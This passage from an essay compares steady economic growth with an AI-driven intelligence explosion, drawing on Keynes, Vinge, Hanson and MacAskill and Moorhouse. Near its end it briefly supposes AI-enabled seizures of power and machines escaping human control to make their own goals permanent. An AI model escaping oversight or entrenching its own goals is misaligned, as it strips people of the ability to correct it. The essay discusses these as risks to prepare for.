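| 1,000 | 100,000 | 280,000 | 10^50, if no limit stops it |

The fast decade puts the world 90 years ahead of the steady path, and the lead stays the same afterward. A historian in 3026 might not think this very important, but a child born at the start of that decade would see a century of change by age ten.

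The steady path brings a 2.5-fold improvement in 80 years, which is slower than people in the richest countries are used to. At the long-run US growth rate of 2% a year, income rises nearly fivefold in that time, so an American born in 1946 has already lived through a rise about twice as large.

A thousand years of growth on the steady path would be unprecedented. By Roodman's and Maddison's estimates, world income per person has risen perhaps 20- to 40-fold since people began farming. At the steady path's rate, incomes would rise that much again in about three centuries.

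### What the last tenfold rise contained

World income per person has risen about 12-fold since 1820, so the past two centuries are the best guide to what the steady path would bring by 2226. These are rough figures for some of the changes.

| | Early nineteenth century | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to pay for an hour of bright light | About five hours | Less than a second |
| Journey from London to New York | Five weeks or more | Eight hours |
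| Children worldwide who die before the age of five | About 4 in 10 | About 1 in 27 |
| American workers who farm | About 3 in 4 | Fewer than 1 in 50 |

A "tenfold" rise is an average of very unequal changes. Light became tens of thousands of times cheaper and crossing the Atlantic became about a hundred times faster, but a haircut takes about as long as it did in 1820. The figures for light are based on estimates William Nordhaus made in the 1990s, for roughly the output of a 75-watt bulb.

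Income figures also miss much of what changed. Nathan Rothschild, then probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably cure today, but there were no antibiotics for him to buy. Statisticians measure growth by comparing the prices of similar products over time, and a new product has no earlier price. They can miss improvements even in old products. Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes had missed nearly all of the fall in the price of light.

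The figures leave out other changes. In 1820 slavery was legal in much of the Americas, and hardly any women could vote. They also omit losses, such as extinct species and a warmer climate. And some things have not become more plentiful, such as land in central London.

If the next tenfold rise is similar, people in 2226 will own things that no billionaire can buy today, but parts of their lives will have hardly changed. They might find our rates of cancer or dementia as shocking as we find the child mortality of 1820.

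### How much of it people foresaw

Many leading economists of the early nineteenth century thought that a fixed supply of land would eventually end growth, as Bibow (2024) explains in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*.

The historian Thomas Macaulay did much better. In 1830 he imagined the British Isles of 1930 with fifty million inhabitants, all better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day. He said many people would think this prediction insane. The islands had about 49 million people in 1930, and they were far richer than the English of 1830. But Macaulay also expected railways to replace every road and steam to power all travel, and by 1930 the roads were full of cars.

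That year the economist John Maynard Keynes looked another century ahead in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the essay from which Bibow takes his title. Although the Great Depression was beginning, he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Bibow finds that these countries are on track to reach or exceed the forecast, even though two of its assumptions failed. Keynes assumed no major wars and no large increase in population, but the Second World War began nine years later and the world's population has since quadrupled.

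Keynes was much worse at predicting how people would live. He thought that once people had met their basic needs, they would prefer free time to more goods, and that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough. He also expected them to regard the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Neither has happened, and full-time employees in rich countries still typically work 35 to 40 hours a week.

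Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* blames the distribution of income, because working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have taken most of the gains since then. Keynes's own essay distinguishes needs that people feel whatever others have from the desire to be ahead of others, which may have no limit. That desire seems a better explanation, because well-paid professionals could most easily afford a fifteen-hour week but often work the longest hours.

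Forecasts of particular inventions have fared worse than forecasts of growth. In 1900, for example, the American writer John Elfreth Watkins predicted that pneumatic tubes would deliver shopping and that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. In *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander finds that Watkins was mostly wrong, and was right mainly about technologies slightly beyond those of his time.

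Macaulay and Keynes both predicted well when they relied on compound growth, but badly when they described what people would do with the wealth it produced. So even if growth stays steady, someone could forecast income in 2126 fairly well and still have no idea how people will spend their days.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that an intelligence explosion would make even this kind of forecast impossible. He compared it to the rise of human beings. Animals adapt mostly as fast as natural selection allows, but people can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that did this even faster would bring an equally large change, and that developments people had expected in a million years might arrive within a century. At that point,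 he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He noted that science fiction writers had already begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge's claim that we cannot predict what follows the Singularity mainly concerns minds of a better kind than ours, not just faster ones. He suspects that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would not arrive at any human insight. A human mind run at high speed would similarly be only a faster version of something we know. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

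In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on these ideas for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge was used to hearing that human-level machines were impossible, but this time the most frequent objection was to his claim that people could not understand superhuman minds. Three of the replies follow.

- *Hanson* rejected a comparison between people facing superhuman minds and goldfish facing people. Goldfish can't think abstractly at all. People can, so they should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a cleverer mind.
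- *Nick Bostrom* argued that the people who build a superintelligence could influence what it wants, and that knowing what a powerful mind wants reveals a lot about what it will do. He added that if the future were completely unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to prepare for it.
- *Michael Nielsen*, a physicist, pointed out that some things are impossible for any mind. Nothing can send a signal faster than light, for example, and some mathematical problems would take even the best computer too long to solve.

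Vinge conceded part of the argument. He restated his claim to be that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and he denied that anything would become infinite. He had also come to find a more modest possibility more plausible than he once had, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He still intuitively favoured the stronger claim, but admitted he had no decisive argument for it.

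In a follow-up, *Singularity*, Hanson accepted the weaker wording and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree it is hard to picture what our descendants will become if they keep improving their technology for a billion years. The dispute was over whether anything so strange could happen soon.

The weaker claim seems right, but it makes unpredictability a matter of degree. Nielsen's limits are the most reliable knowledge we have about a world of superhuman minds, although they rule out very little. Knowing the speed of light would not have helped Macaulay foresee the car. Bostrom's approach would reveal much more, but it works only if builders can give a machine the values they intend.

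### A century in a decade

An explosion could be very disruptive even if people understood every invention in it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this by replaying the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The first people land on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

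Technology would speed up, but human thought, conversation and learning would not. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology advances at its normal pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think a real century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if people keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. They estimate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Once AI matches human researchers, they expect AI research effort to grow ten-million-fold over the following ten years, even on conservative assumptions. This leaves a lot of room for delays from slow experiments and scarce equipment.

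Their calculation averages progress over all fields, so mathematics, computing and simulation could account for most of the century's worth of progress while medicine made none. In the economists' task models, however, weak links limit how much people gain from such uneven progress. Such a decade might bewilder a mathematician but seem ordinary to a hospital patient. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would get far more out of each experiment and that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and robots. That should narrow the gap between fields, but ten years is not long to build and staff new laboratories.

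A century of progress in a decade is also slower growth than most people would guess. At ten times the steady path's pace, technology grows by about 12% a year. If the century is instead measured as a hundred years of US growth at 2%, the rate is about 22%. Both are below the 30% that economists call explosive, so growth could be extremely disruptive without counting as explosive.

### An attempt to describe the other side

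Hanson followed up his objection to Vinge by trying to predict such a world in detail. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would follow if cheap software copies of human brains, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), replaced human workers.

Anyone who can train one em to do a job can copy it a million times. Competition between copies pushes wages down to a few times the cost of running the hardware, or less. Most ems descend from about a thousand very capable people, and copies of the same person form a clan that shares money and legal responsibility. Ems live in a few hot, dense cities where cooling pipes take up about half the space. They work perhaps 12 hours a day and spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. Many exist only to finish a short task. Ordinary people live comfortably at the edge of this society.

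In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles every few weeks, and the whole era lasts only a year or two. If it doubles every three weeks, an ordinary human would see the economy grow as much in a year as it would in a thousand years on the steady path. But a typical em thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would experience those three weeks as about 58 years, almost the same as the steady path's doubling time of 60 years. The comparison is loose, because Hanson's economy grows mainly by making more ems instead of inventing better technology. Still, how much change someone experiences in a lifetime depends on how fast they think.

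Hanson describes ems as no stranger than we would seem to our ancestors. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of possible futures if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall, according to Alexander's *Book Review*. Bryan Caplan complains in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that Hanson quietly assumes ems are as human as we are. Caplan argues that if Hanson were neutral on that question, about half the book would cover biological people.

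More seriously, events since 2016 cast doubt on Hanson's expectation that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but AI systems trained on data already do a large part of the work at leading AI companies. Much of the book depends on workers with human memories, friendships and fears, so most of its details would not carry over to these systems. Its economics might, since AI workers can also be copied cheaply. The book shows that people can reason carefully about a world after an explosion, but that their conclusions depend heavily on guessing which technology comes first.

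### Does the steady path end up just as strange?

Holden Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that slow progress leads to an equally strange future. He draws a timeline of the galaxy on which life spreads from Earth to other stars, and he thinks the technology that makes this possible could arrive this century. A more conservative person might expect it to take 500 years, or even 100,000 years with many collapses along the way. The difference is less than a pixel wide on a timeline that covers billions of years, so either way we live just before life fills an empty galaxy.

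Someone can avoid this conclusion by denying that people or their machines will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky lists several reasons settlement might never happen, including extinction and unforeseen obstacles to space travel, and gives them a combined probability of more than 50%. But he thinks ruling it out altogether would take remarkable confidence about technology and human choices.

Even slow growth would eventually make the world unfamiliar. On the steady path, technology would be about 300 times today's level after 500 years. People would probably have changed their own bodies and minds well before anyone reached another star. But steady growth may not last long enough to bring these changes, because it could run into limits on energy or gradually fade.

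The comparison also assumes that speed affects only when the future arrives. The two paths look the same on Karnofsky's chart, but they could lead to very different futures for the galaxy. Five hundred years is about 20 generations, each of which can notice its predecessors' mistakes and correct some of them. If people learn to build conscious machines, a society that spends two centuries arguing about the machines' rights may well reach a different answer from one that has to decide in two years, and the answer could affect far more minds than have ever lived. Karnofsky accepts that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive now.

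### Institutions that keep human time

Most institutions run on schedules that don't depend on technology. At ten times the steady pace, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of progress. A child who started school at five and left university at 22 would graduate into a world 170 years more advanced than the one they started school in. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the last major international agreement on outer space stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. At the faster pace, that period would contain nearly 600 years of progress.

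Slow institutions can also restrain an explosion. In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so he expected a surge instead of a singularity. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but agreed that a slow one would be much safer. His greatest fear was an explosion during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win.

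Slow institutions protect people from a new technology only if its developers need their permission. A new drug needs trials and a regulator's approval, so medicine can't easily outrun its safeguards. But a company can release software in a day, and an army can develop a weapon in secret. AI research, which becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half in Chan and colleagues' calculation, also needs no such permission. The speed of change therefore matters separately from where it leads, and it matters most where a mistake can do great harm before any institution reacts.

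AI could help institutions keep up, for example by forecasting a policy's effects or checking whether a country is obeying a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such help to be valuable, but note that officials often can't use the best AI systems for sensitive work and may not trust advice they dislike.

### Planning for each path

On the steady path, long plans make sense. Someone can train for a 40-year career, and a government can spend 20 years building a railway that pays for itself over the next 60. Governments can try a policy, see what goes wrong and change it. People's grandchildren will be about twice as rich as they are, which is a reason to leave some of the expensive problems to them. Keynes expected this kind of change to come gradually, as more and more people stopped having to worry about basic needs.

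If an explosion is near, much of this planning loses its value. A slow search for new drugs achieves little if AI will soon do it far faster. One response is to leave every problem except the safety of AI itself to future machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this for two kinds of problem:

- *Some problems arrive before the help does.* A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and then control the more capable systems that could have stopped it.
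- *Some solutions are available only early.* Today, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits of superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

They suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, so there may be little time left to agree on one.

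They also suggest ways to slow the fastest part. Improving AI software sooner would leave less room for a sudden jump later, but it is risky because it also brings the explosion closer and leaves less time to prepare. Temporary bans on irreversible decisions look safer. For example, countries could agree not to send settlers or machines beyond the solar system until people have had time to consider who should own the stars. Such a ban would have almost no downside if growth stayed steady.

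### How long today's choices last

The effects of political choices usually fade. Laws change, empires break up, and each generation rejects some of its parents' values. Some choices, such as driving a species to extinction, have lasting effects on any path, but most of what a government decides in 2026 would have little visible effect after two centuries of steady growth.

An explosion might make political choices last much longer. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides, and has eventually died. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an army of machines could stay loyal indefinitely, and that a regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them exactly, as religions have copied their scriptures. Countries might also sign treaties that machines enforce forever, even if both sides come to regret them. Karnofsky imagines societies of digital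 people whose surroundings reset whenever the wrong religion or ruler becomes popular. Whoever designed such a society might fix its values for billions of years.

Permanent rule by a few people would require AI whose values stay the same under every pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is no widely accepted way to make advanced AI reliably follow human intentions, and a dictator would face the same difficulty. Such rule is not possible yet, but machines that escaped human control might make their own goals permanent instead. A slower path would not remove either danger, since the same technology could still arrive in a later century, but it would give people more time to decide which choices to keep reversible.
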